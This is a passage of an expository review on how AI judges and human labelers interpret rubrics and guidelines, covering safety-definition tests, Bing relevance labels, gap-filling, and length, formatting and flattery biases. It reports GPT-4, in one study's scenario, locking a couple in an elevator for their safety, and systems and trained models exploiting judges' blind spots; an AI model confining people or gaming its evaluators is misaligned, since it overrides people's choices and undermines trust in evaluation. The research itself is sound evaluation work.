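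Removing the definition changed the judges' accuracy by no more than about two percentage points. The researchers then tried two altered definitions. Under one, any mention of self-harm was safe and any sexual content was unsafe. Under the other, even neutral information about a sensitive subject was unsafe, so a judge should have flagged a request for resources on self-harm. On a set of prompts in four languages, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their labels to fit these definitions, but they changed only about 5%.

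When Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and kept the same criteria, the judges adapted more than twice as well. Most could also apply an absurd rule under which only ball sports were unsafe, although the Claude models and one other got 15% to 45% of genuinely dangerous prompts wrong under that rule. Failure to understand the definitions therefore doesn't fully explain the judges' weaker results with the original labels. The word "unsafe" seems to bring in a standard from training that competes with the definition in the prompt. As a result, a company's guideline helps least where its policy differs from the usual one, which is where the company needs it most.

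It is hard to say whether people would do better, because Alloula and colleagues did not give the altered definitions to human labelers, who also have their own ideas about safety.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria while leaving the answers unchanged, which should have reversed every verdict. Only 17% of verdicts changed for answers from one model and 32% for answers from another. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and another small model wrote the reversed criteria, so these rates are weak evidence about the best judges of 2026.

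The numbers assigned to rubric levels can also affect an AI judge's scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rubric levels but kept their descriptions, then converted the scores back to the original scale. A judge that relied only on the descriptions would give the same scores apart from random variation. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, reversing the numbers never improved consistency, and GPT-4o-mini had the largest drop on three of the benchmarks.

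More recent models still make some familiar mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a rubric that required a program's visible text to be in Chinese. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an English version because the text matched the language of the user's request. Matching the user's language is a sensible general rule, but the rubric overrode it. In another case, a rubric required similar software tests to share one adjustable template. GPT-5.4 passed the code after finding some tests that did, but overlooked repetitive ones that did not. A hurried labeler could easily have made the same mistake, though GPT-5.4 was not under time pressure. These are individual examples, so they do not show how often such mistakes happen.

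### Search labels at Bing

Search offers a better test of interpretation because the person who wrote a query knows what it meant. Thomas and colleagues began with a 2004 collection from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. The assessors who labeled its documents had also written the search topics, so the researchers treated their labels as the correct answers.

Their prompt for GPT-4 closely followed the assessors' instructions. They told the model to imagine writing a report on the topic and to give a page 2 if it was mainly about the topic or contained vital information, 1 if any of it would be useful in the report, and 0 otherwise. The researchers tried 32 versions of the prompt, with and without five optional features. Agreement with the assessors, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. An earlier study of the same collection found kappas of 0.24 to 0.52 for crowd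 workers and 0.58 for people working in a controlled laboratory.

Half of the versions called the model a "search quality rater", partly to invoke Google's published guidelines, but this lowered kappa by an average of 0.04. Asking for separate scores for topicality and trustworthiness before the overall score raised kappa by 0.21, although the researchers had not defined either term. They think working in steps probably helped more than the particular qualities they chose.

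The researchers then paraphrased the best prompt 42 times. Kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, and they could not tell from reading the paraphrases which would do well. The original prompt, which described a top-scoring page as "highly relevant, very helpful for this query", had a kappa of 0.64. A chattier version with the phrase "great match" reached 0.72. A human assessor would probably treat the two as the same instruction. Choosing the best paraphrase was still fairly safe, because in 989 of 1,000 random splits of the data, the winner on one half beat the original prompt on the other.

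At Bing, the gold labels came from people judging the results of their own searches. The company had about 2.5 million pairs of better and worse results, from around fifty countries. Thomas and colleagues compared each type of labeler with Bing's typical crowd workers:

| Labeler | Relative accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | baseline | 1 |
| Best crowd workers, with training and close oversight | +19% | 5 |
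| Employees, mainly scientists and engineers | +24% | 8 |
| GPT-4 with the best prompt | +28% | 1/20 |

GPT-4 ranked first when the standard was what searchers wanted. The paper mentions crowd workers who misread queries like "chase", which are meant to reach a particular site, but it does not separately report how GPT-4 did on those queries. But because Bing used searchers' labels to choose its prompt, it avoided selecting one that reproduced the crowd's misunderstandings.

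Thomas and colleagues call this "in some ways" an easy case, since GPT-4 was trained on web text and was judging web text. Their test data also included clear descriptions of what each searcher wanted, and they expect labels to be less accurate without such descriptions.

### Objections to replacing relevance assessors

Some search researchers had opposed the change from the start. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) saw a role for models in assisting assessors, and found that GPT-3.5's labels produced much the same ranking of search systems as human labels. They still argued against giving up human assessment, because search engines serve people and because AI judges would end up evaluating systems that contain similar AI models. In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff (2024) argued that retrieval and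 evaluation are the same problem. A program that can reliably identify the relevant documents could be the search engine, so using it as the judge assumes that no system can do better.

In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) responded to a study of UMBRELA, an open reproduction of Bing's labeler. The study ranked 75 search systems using UMBRELA's labels and again using human labels, then compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Tau was 0.89, and its authors concluded that the AI labels could replace manual ones. Clarke and Dietz found that tau fell to 0.51 among the top 20 systems, the ones researchers most want to tell apart. Some of the drop may be noise, because people had judged only 27 queries.

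One team deliberately tried to exploit AI judging by using GPT-4o's relevance judgments to order its results. Its system ranked fifth under UMBRELA but 28th under human judges. Clarke and Dietz also simulated what would happen if every system used UMBRELA to reorder its results. Human judges would have rated the reordered systems higher, so UMBRELA's labels were useful. But UMBRELA gave twelve of the systems scores above 0.95, while human judges gave the same twelve 0.68 to 0.72.

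Clarke and Dietz call the resemblance between the AI's prompt and the assessors' instructions "superficial" because a model has no task of its own for which a document could be useful. But a paid rater guessing what a stranger meant by "mercury" has no such task either, and Bing's comparison suggests that GPT-4's guesses were better than most raters'. The argument about circularity is harder to answer, because an accurate judge can become misleading once developers build systems to score well with it, a risk Thomas and colleagues acknowledge. The dispute was still open in January 2026, when *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) called heavy reliance on automated assessment risky.

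### Experts and AI graders side by side

The search results and Lee and colleagues' experiments involved models now several generations old. Newer studies often have people and an AI grader judge the same work, then compare how often the AI agrees with people to how often people agree with each other. For HealthBench, OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. For GDPval, a 2025 benchmark of professional work, it reported that its automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

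Several other comparisons also found that AI judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and an AI judge decided whether 90 chatbot responses violated particular rules. The judge agreed with people on 86.7% of decisions (a kappa of 0.71), and people agreed with each other on 88.9% (0.76). For *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), three annotators scored 100 pairs using the AI judge's procedure. Their kappas with the judge were 0.69, 0.60 and 0.70, compared with 0.62 among themselves. Agreement was weaker on criteria such as consistency between turns of a conversation, partly because the annotators differed over how strictly a model had to keep its earlier commitments.

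These graders also influence training. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, to decide whether answers satisfy each item in a rubric, and bases the training rewards on those decisions. Two of the researchers checked 664 of the decisions and agreed with 89.3%. If they were right about the ones they disagreed with, about one decision in ten gave the wrong signal.

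Agreement with human labelers is a useful standard only if the labelers worked carefully. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, asked 124 crowd workers to mark factual errors in short hotel descriptions. Only 24% passed the attention checks, one of which was a description of a Dubai hotel with views over the Hudson River. Experts who reviewed a sample found that slightly more than half of the marked errors were not errors. Two AI judges, Gemma 3 and o3-mini, passed the attention check, but o3-mini marked very few errors. GPT-4o marked 556, compared with about 320 in each of two sets of human annotations. When the researchers told the models to be more lenient and included an example of a correct description, the models marked more errors.

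High agreement also does not prove that anyone followed the rubric. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out that an AI judge and a person can choose the same winner even when the rubric does not determine one.

### Separating the task's errors from the model's

An AI judge may disagree with a gold label because the model made a mistake or because the task is difficult even for careful people. Xu and colleagues tried to separate these causes by giving the judge's instructions to annotators who had no part in creating the gold labels. They tested the method on four educational tasks with ordered categories, such as rating how far a teacher's reply builds on what a student said.

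Two graduate students received the same instructions and codebooks as the models. They labeled 40 items per task in short sessions with no time limit, to reduce mistakes from tiredness and haste. The researchers called a label one step away from the gold label a boundary error, and a label two or more steps away a conceptual error.

For each kind of error, they estimated how much of the model's error rate came from the task:

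task-driven error = model's rate × human rate / (human rate + model's rate)

They attributed the rest of the model's boundary errors to the model itself. If the model makes boundary errors on 30% of items and the annotators on 20%, the task-driven part is 0.30 × 0.20 / 0.50, or 12% of items, which leaves 18% for the model.

Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks. Almost all of the improvement came from a reduction in the error attributed to the model, while the error attributed to the task changed by less than one percentage point. Better prompts had a similar effect. The researchers conclude that a team can use a quick test with a few annotators to estimate how much it could gain from a better model or prompt before spending money on either.

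The formula itself produces some of this pattern. If the model in the example improves from 30% errors to 20%, the task-driven part falls only from 12% to 10%, while the model's part falls from 18% to 10%. The formula therefore attributes four-fifths of the improvement to the model's part, regardless of which items the model now gets right. It also attributes half of the model's errors to the model when the model errs as often as people do. It uses only overall error rates, so it does not account for whether people and the model got the same items wrong.

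Dividing errors into boundary and conceptual ones may be more useful in practice. On the teacher-reply task, the annotators made boundary errors most often, and optimising the prompt with 200 labeled examples improved the model's accuracy substantially. On a task about tutors' teaching moves, the annotators made fewer errors overall, but these were mostly conceptual, and better prompts hardly helped the model. This evidence is suggestive at best, since it comes from only two annotators and four tasks.

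The main difficulty for a guideline's author is that "task-driven" errors can come from misleading wording or from answers that are inherently hard to judge, and the author can fix only the wording. If a misleading sentence leads both the annotators and the model to prefer answers that sound tentative, the method counts much of that error as task-driven. To tell the two causes apart, the author could rewrite the sentence, give the new version to another pair of annotators and to the model, and see whether both make fewer errors on the affected items.

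## Filling in what the guideline leaves open

When a guideline is vague or leaves a point out, the labeler has to assume something in order to choose a label. Usually the assumption is harmless, but it becomes an interpretive failure when the guideline's authors would have rejected it. These failures come from gaps in the guideline rather than from misleading sentences, which an author can rewrite.

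### The suicide hotline number

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which OpenAI's labelers ranked answers to requests about self-harm. Some labelers favoured answers that referred the user to a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions. The researchers attribute this to underspecified instructions, which can leave labelers to rely on their personal biases.

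Suppose a user writes about wanting to hurt themselves and does not mention a country. Two answers are equally sympathetic, but answer A gives the number of a US crisis line and answer B suggests looking up a local one. The instructions ask for a supportive, useful answer and include nothing about where users live. A labeler who pictures an American user prefers A because it gives the user something to do immediately.

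The company records that A won but not what the labeler assumed. With enough labels like this, the language model learns to include the number, even for a user in Jakarta. Mu and colleagues document only the labelers' preference, and the rest of this sequence is an inference from how RLHF works.

OpenAI had warned InstructGPT's labelers against similar assumptions, such as taking "football" to mean American football. But few people would connect that example with a question about suicide. Extra labelers would not help much if most lived in the United States, while one labeler in Indonesia could spot the problem immediately.

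Researchers who notice a gap can add a sentence to the instructions, but that doesn't change the old labels. Mu and colleagues note that fixing such issues often means relabeling or collecting new data, which is slow and expensive. For the hotline labels, a program can at least search for a phone number. But Mu and colleagues also warn that gaps can make models overcautious or judgmental, and no simple search would find all the labels responsible for that.

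### Gaps and ignored instructions

If the instructions had told labelers never to assume the user's country, choosing A would have been a different mistake, because the labeler would have forgotten or ignored a clear rule. One way to tell the two mistakes apart is to ask the guideline's author to point to the sentence that the label contradicts. If the author can find one, the labeler needs more time, training or checking; otherwise, the author needs to add the missing rule to the guideline.

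*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) makes a similar distinction in discussing the work of Buyl and colleagues. When the principles clearly favour one answer and the labeler picks the other, the paper treats this as misreading or ignoring the text, not as discretion. In practice, the distinction depends on which text the labeler had, because labelers can't misread or ignore a principle they were never shown.

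When a rubric is vague, it is harder to tell whether a judge ignored it or interpreted it differently. *PReMISE* gives the example of a rubric that requires answers to be "helpful, factual, and clear". An AI judge might give a high score to a fluent answer telling a customer that electronics can be returned within 60 days, although the shop's policy allows only 30. The judge may have ignored the rubric, or it may have taken "factual" to mean free of obvious falsehoods, since the rubric doesn't require checking answers against the shop's policy. The rubric's writer could find out by adding "according to the attached policy"; if the judge still passes the answer, it is ignoring the rubric.

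### Whose view the question asks for

A guideline can define its terms well and still leave out what kind of judgment the labeler should make. Röttger and colleagues distinguish two kinds of labeling. In *descriptive* labeling, researchers want people's own views, to study how those views differ. In *prescriptive* labeling, they want everyone to apply one standard, such as a social media company's content policy. If two labelers disagree about whether a joke is hateful, researchers in a descriptive project learn something about the labelers' beliefs, whereas in a prescriptive project the disagreement means that somebody misapplied the guideline or that the guideline is inadequate.

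According to Röttger and colleagues, most creators of language datasets have not dealt with this choice. They reviewed 11 datasets about hate speech and other abuse, and two did not clearly fit either description. One of these, by Talat and Hovy, came with 11 detailed criteria for hate speech, which looks prescriptive. But one criterion was that a post uses a "problematic" hashtag, and labelers could only apply it by using their own opinion of the hashtag.

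Labelers asked to apply a standard can still disagree about what it leaves undefined. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, people given only a short definition of hate speech agreed with each other no more than people giving their personal views. The definition was abuse aimed at a protected group or its members, but it did not define "abusive". The researchers made agreement difficult by choosing only posts that had split three earlier annotators two to one, so the missing definition may matter less for ordinary posts.

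People from different backgrounds can also fill the same gap in a guideline differently. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. More targeted prompts reduced racial bias in the labels but did not eliminate it.

### Facts and rule violations

Suppose an apartment building bans large dogs. A researcher could ask labelers whether the dog in a photograph is large, or whether it breaks the rule. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) found that questions like these produce different labels, even though both answers should depend on the same fact, which here is the dog's size.

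The researchers wrote four simple codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy for school meals, a pet code for apartment buildings and a comment policy for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they used 2,000 images or comments and recruited labelers on Mechanical Turk, with 20 people per item in each of two conditions. In the factual condition, people reported whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if a person reported any of the three. In the rule condition, people read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then selected the features that justified their decision.

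The factual condition produced more violations, by an average of less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. If 12 of 20 people say that a dog is large but only 8 say that it breaks the rule, a majority vote makes it a violation in the factual dataset but not in the other.

The researchers also tested each item separately. Labels differed significantly between the two conditions for 38% of meals, and for 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about. They differed significantly for only 3.5% of comments, which is no more than chance could produce at the 5% significance level the researchers used, although the average difference for comments was still significant.

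The gap could have arisen because people in the factual condition did not know what their answers were for. To test this, the researchers ran another version that gave the context, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. The answers still differed significantly from those in the rule condition. For meals and pets, the context did not significantly change the factual answers.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation of the results, that people give the benefit of the doubt when their judgment could harm somebody. Deciding that a medium-sized dog breaks the pet code could force its owner to move, whereas calling the dog large is at worst a poor description.

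They then trained models on both kinds of label and tested how well each model predicted people's direct judgments about the rules. Models trained on factual labels were less accurate and more often predicted violations where people saw none. On average, accuracy fell about as much as it did from adding 20% to 40% label noise or removing 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching to labels from the rule condition improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% from switching to a larger model.

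These results matter for rubrics that break a judgment into yes-or-no features and then calculate a verdict from them. The calculated verdicts may be too harsh if the rubric's author wants to know what people would consider a violation, while people's direct judgments may be too lenient if the author wants the rule applied strictly. Labelers can't tell which the author wants unless the guideline specifies it. The study tested people, so it doesn't show whether AI judges would also answer the two questions differently.

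### How AI judges interpret broad rules

Anthropic let crowdworkers decide much of what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and Constitutional AI gave a model similar freedom. Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model too much room to decide what is harmful. OpenAI developed narrower rules partly for this reason.

He et al. give an extreme example of this discretion. They told GPT-4 it was operating an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. In the scenario, a deadly virus had caused a lockdown, and a couple who seemed unaware of it insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 decided to lock them in the elevator for their own safety. The First Law does not specify whether confinement counts as harm, or how much confinement a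 risk of infection can justify. GPT-4 later released the couple, reasoning that keeping them any longer would do more harm than good.

For a more systematic test, the researchers adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and had five open models judge whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied. They ran each judge without advice on how to interpret the rule, with an instruction to read it narrowly, and with one to read it broadly. When the narrow and broad readings led to opposite verdicts, they checked which verdict the model had reached without advice.

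On average, all five models leaned towards broad readings. Broad readings dominated for a rule about minimising existential risks to humanity, but most of the models gave a narrow reading to a rule against harming or offending "any non-western cultural tradition".

Even so, the models often reached different verdicts. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. This measure is sensitive, since if each model in a panel of five independently departed from the usual reading 13% of the time, the panel would split about half the time. But the panel split on some rules in more than 85% of conversations, including one that required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

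The researchers' rewording may have contributed to this. Anthropic wrote the original rules for choosing between two responses, and He and colleagues turned them into requirements for a single response. A judge comparing two soup recipes can pick the one closer to the principle or treat them as equal. If it sees only one recipe, it has to decide whether a response that expresses no desires breaks the rule, which doesn't cover that case.

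Courts have established methods for interpreting unclear laws, and He and colleagues adapted 12 of them as instructions for AI judges. They tested these instructions on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. Judges given no such instruction disagreed the most, or nearly the most, on all five. Many of the methods reduced disagreement on a rule to minimise assumptions about the user, but only a few did so on the rule about humanity's benefit.

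In a separate experiment, the researchers used a model to rewrite rules so that different methods of interpretation would lead to the same verdict. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 if all verdicts match and 1 if they split evenly. One rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The revised rule required responses not to "promote or condone" such things, and average entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.03.

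Most of the seven people who reviewed the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. But a neutral description of medieval torture instruments would break a strict reading of the old rule and satisfy the new one. The judge may have become more consistent partly because the new rule is less strict. He et al. acknowledge that their method does not guarantee agreement with the rule author's intent.

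### Cultural errors in four countries

Rewording a guideline can't fill a gap if the reader lacks knowledge the guideline's author took for granted. *JuICE* (2026) tests AI judges on 1,050 responses written for users in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, in English and the main local languages. The responses include stories, creative ideas and practical advice. Native speakers marked passages that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong, and two AI models marked others. The researchers kept a passage only if everyone who checked it agreed it was an error.

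Many of these cultural errors involve no false statement. For example, a story set in Indonesia describes jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies. An American contractor told to find cultural errors could easily miss this too, so the test compares AI judges with local people, not labelers in general.

The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 55% of the errors, and 46% of the passages it marked were errors in the dataset. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.51 out of 1. The 46% may slightly understate its accuracy, because the dataset leaves out errors on which the human checkers disagreed. But no judge caught more than 48% of the errors that people had found themselves. The six best judges caught 36% to 72% of obvious language mistakes, but only 19% to 31% of cases where a response left out essential cultural context.

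The researchers then gave Gemma 4, an open Google model, definitions of the error categories and examples of each. It found 39% of the errors instead of 34%, but it also marked more passages wrongly, so its F1 score rose only from 0.43 to 0.44. Examples limited to simple errors, such as wrong facts and grammatical mistakes, made it worse at finding four of the five subtler kinds. The small overall gain suggests that vague instructions were not the main obstacle. The researchers note that a prompt cannot make up for cultural knowledge the model lacks.

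### Whether AI judges share one default

Different labelers fill gaps in a guideline with different assumptions, and replacing them with AI judges might leave only one set of assumptions. The most direct test of this so far is *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026). Three trained examiners and 26 AI judges marked the same 15 answers to questions in the style of the Thai bar exam, using the same official regulation and model answers.

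The marks were close on ten of the answers. The other five answered a question about the authority of company directors. The regulation does not specify how to mark an answer that reaches the correct conclusion but leaves out the decisive section of the law. Two of the examiners treated the omission as a minor fault and gave such answers 6 to 8 out of 10, while the third gave them 1 or 2.

The researchers compared the judges' average marks on three answers with this omission. Of the 26 AI judges, 22 were in or near the lenient examiners' range, and three were between the two ranges. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, with an average of 2.3, came close to the strict examiner, and it did not stay within that examiner's range. The lenient group included models of every size and price, from every company in the test. This is good evidence of a shared default on one point of Thai law, but three answers to one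 question can't show how common such defaults are. It also isn't clear that the lenient reading is wrong.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that choosing an AI judge by its agreement with a panel of people favours the majority reading. That would be true even if the strict examiner had understood the regulation as its authors intended.

Buyl and colleagues found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally had similar priorities when principles conflicted over a pair of answers, with democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views mostly near the top. The human labelers of one dataset gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty.

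Other studies found much less uniformity. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three AI judges checked 5,000 responses against OpenAI's Model Spec and reached a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.42. Most disagreements came from different interpretations of the text rather than oversights. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted one response for giving only educational examples and admitting to having no access to proprietary algorithms. OpenAI's o3 rejected the same response for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that agreement was particularly weak on cultural sensitivity, where interpretations varied with the model and the language.

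These findings are compatible if models lean in the same direction but set different thresholds. On the Thai exam, two judges that gave the same answer a 6 and an 8 would both count as lenient, but they would disagree about whether it deserved at least a 7.

For a single company, the number of models it uses as judges matters more than the number of models that share a default. Suppose 30% of its labelers assume that every user is American. The hotline answer then wins 30% of its comparisons, and the reward model learns to prefer the alternative. If the company uses a single AI judge instead, the hotline answer wins either every comparison or none, depending on whether the judge always or never makes that assumption.

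Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, tested 17 models on hate speech in Bangla and found that small changes to the instructions could change the labels. Larger models were not consistently more reliable. If a company uses one AI judge, editing a seemingly unrelated sentence in the guideline may therefore change how the judge labels cases the guideline doesn't cover.

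### Noticing the gap

A labeler who finds an instruction unclear can ask about it, and the author can add the answer to the guideline, as OpenAI's summarisation team did with its list of frequently asked questions. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that forcing a model to give a verdict on a borderline case removes this chance to refine the text. A longer rubric may not solve the problem, because it contains more terms to interpret. One detailed rubric for political content refers to "legitimate viewpoints", which people from different political traditions would define differently. The model has to apply one meaning, and its verdict then looks as if it followed directly from the rubric.

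Developers can instead ask the judge to state its assumptions. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* tested GPT-6.1-sol, a recent reasoning model, on 400 cases in which the criteria favored different winners and the rubric did not specify how to weigh them. In 29.8% of cases, the model chose a winner without stating the necessary assumption. In the rest, it either stated its assumption or did not choose a winner, and either response would have alerted the rubric's author to the gap.

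A team can also run several AI judges and look for disagreements. This would have exposed the problem with many of the rules that He and colleagues tested, but it would have been less reliable on the Thai exam. If a team had picked three of the 26 judges at random, there was a 59% chance that all three would be lenient, in which case the team might never have learned that the regulation left anything open.

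## Judging by easy cues instead of the written criteria

Labelers can also fail to apply a criterion that the guideline states clearly. Comparing every sentence of a summary with a news article is slow, and a labeler with three minutes for the whole task may instead look for wording that also appears in the article. Copied wording is an easy cue, a feature that takes seconds to check and stands in for a criterion that takes much longer. Length, formatting, a confident tone and agreement with the user can also be easy cues.

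Labelers keep using easy cues because those cues usually lead to the right label. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested AI judges that compare two answers about an image. In 32% of the original pairs, the more informative-sounding answer was wrong, so a judge that ignored the image and always picked the more informative-sounding answer would be right 68% of the time. The AI judges scored above 65%. But when the researchers rebalanced the data so that the more informative-sounding answer was wrong in half the pairs, the judges did only slightly better than guessing.

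Labelers who prefer a feature may be applying the guidelines correctly. OpenAI's 2020 summarisation guidelines counted coverage in a summary's favor, and a longer summary usually covers more, so a labeler who prefers it may have read both summaries with care. Researchers can test whether labelers are judging length or coverage by padding a summary with empty phrases and leaving its content the same. If the padding wins it more votes, labelers are using length as a cue, whereas if only added facts win votes, they are rewarding coverage.

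### Copied sentences

Ziegler and colleagues told labelers to mark down summaries that contained information that wasn't in the text, but didn't mention copying. After training on 60,000 labels, their model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labelers preferred the model's summary to the human-written one for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Copying the first three sentences of the text did slightly better than the trained model on both.

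The researchers suspected that some labelers looked for copying as a quick way to check that a summary was accurate. The team had not noticed or penalised this habit.

They also offered a more innocent explanation, that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The original model copied occasionally, and its copied sentences were true, so careful labelers would have rewarded them too. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, the copying model was accurate on 26 of the Reddit posts and 29 of the news articles. Another version, trained on human-written summaries before it was trained on labels, copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit posts and 30% on news articles, but it was accurate on just 11 and 20. When it paraphrased, it often swapped names or merged sentences that did not belong together. Labelers preferred the copying model to this version on 80% of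 Reddit posts and 74% of news articles, and a labeler who had checked every claim would probably have preferred it too.

Ziegler and colleagues point out that accuracy alone does not explain why copied sentences also beat summaries written by people. Stiennon and colleagues later found a likely reason for news articles. They looked at 20 cases in which a labeler had scored an article's first three sentences at least three points higher, on a seven-point scale, than the human-written summary. The human-written summary left out a key point in 13 cases and included information that was not in the article in 10. The human-written summaries came from "highlights" on news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. Both faults violate the written criteria, so labelers who preferred the copied sentences may have been following the guideline.

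The Reddit result looks more like a case of labelers relying on an easy cue. In 2019, labelers preferred the first three sentences of a post to the user's own summary 97% of the time. In 2020, with trained and closely supervised labelers, simple extracts from Reddit posts did poorly. The comparison is not exact, because the 2020 team had filtered the posts and kept only human-written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. Length may also have affected the 2019 result, since the generated summaries were 55 to 75 tokens long. Still, the reversal is hard to explain if both groups of labelers applied the same standards.

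### Length

Stiennon and colleagues' labelers preferred news extracts to human-written summaries, but the extracts were about 50% longer. The extracts averaged 475 characters and a quality score of 6.23 out of 7, compared with 314 characters and 5.54 for the summaries. Among the extracts, each additional 100 characters went with a score about 0.34 points higher. At that rate, the 161-character difference accounts for about 0.55 points, or roughly four-fifths of the extracts' lead. The longer extracts also scored higher for coverage, which was one of the written criteria, so this doesn't show that labelers were judging by length itself.

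An early test of AI judges found that they preferred longer answers more strongly than people did. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 judge conversations that Anthropic's crowdworkers had already compared. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the longer answer. GPT-4 usually agreed when they had chosen the longer answer, but much less often when they had chosen the shorter one. On a measure where 0 means length makes no difference to agreement, GPT-4 scored 0.33 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.43. Some of the gap in agreement may come from the crowdworkers' mistakes. If the longer answer was usually better, their choices of the shorter one would include more mistakes.

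More recent results conflict. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used a model to make answers almost three times longer without adding any facts, then scored each judge by the share of its verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3 scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, so both often rewarded padding. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter version at −0.12. When the shorter answer was truncated and missing content, each of the study's five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

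*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, and found a length bias below 0.011 for all of them. The paper warns against generalising from this result because it used a single rubric and one way of measuring length bias. Both findings may be right. Soumik's pairs differed in little except length, whereas ordinary answers usually differ in quality too, so a judge can use that to choose between them.

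### Formatting

Soumik also compared answers in plain prose with the same answers formatted in Markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold text. Two people judged 30 of these pairs and chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four AI judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. With so few pairs, the human figure could easily be off by ten points or more. The judge at 73% may therefore not be very different from people, but the one at 97% almost certainly is.

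A larger comparison suggests that people like formatting too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature, such as list formatting, then rewrote them again without it, so both versions had been through the same process. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The models in the study preferred the list version about 90% of the time, and reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, so people usually preferred the lists as well.

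The participants chose the answer they preferred and explained why, so their choices show what people like, not what a particular guideline requires. A labeler following InstructGPT's instructions could reasonably prefer a list because it is clearer. Preferring neat formatting becomes a failure when it makes up for a wrong answer. Yin, Wu and colleagues tested this in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) by pairing a correct solution to a maths problem in plain text with an incorrect one laid out like a textbook. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct solution 98% of the time, and Gemma 4, the weakest of the three judges, did so 91% of the time. Formatting seems to have much less influence when one answer is clearly right.

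### Flattery and confident tone

Flattery produced one of the largest gaps between people and AI judges. Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote questions that contained an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and compared neutral answers with ones that praised or agreed with the user. People chose the flattering answer about half the time, while three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75% to 85% of the time.

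The human raters were reading compliments meant for somebody else, and praise for their own opinions might have swayed them more. But the AI judges were also reading compliments meant for somebody else, and they still preferred the flattering answers. Reward models trained on human preference data chose the flattering answers less often than people did, so the AI judges probably did not get this preference from that kind of data.

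For confident tone, the controlled tests cover only models. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, started with pairs of answers that people had already compared. They rewrote the worse answer to include a cue, such as "undoubtedly", and the better one to remove it. They then counted how many of a judge's originally correct verdicts became wrong:

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Confident tone | Flattery or agreement |
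|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.3% | 39.7% |
| Prometheus 7B, trained specially for judging | 51.2% | 53.2% | 68.4% | 45.4% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 10.3% | 14.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 5.9% | 8.1% |

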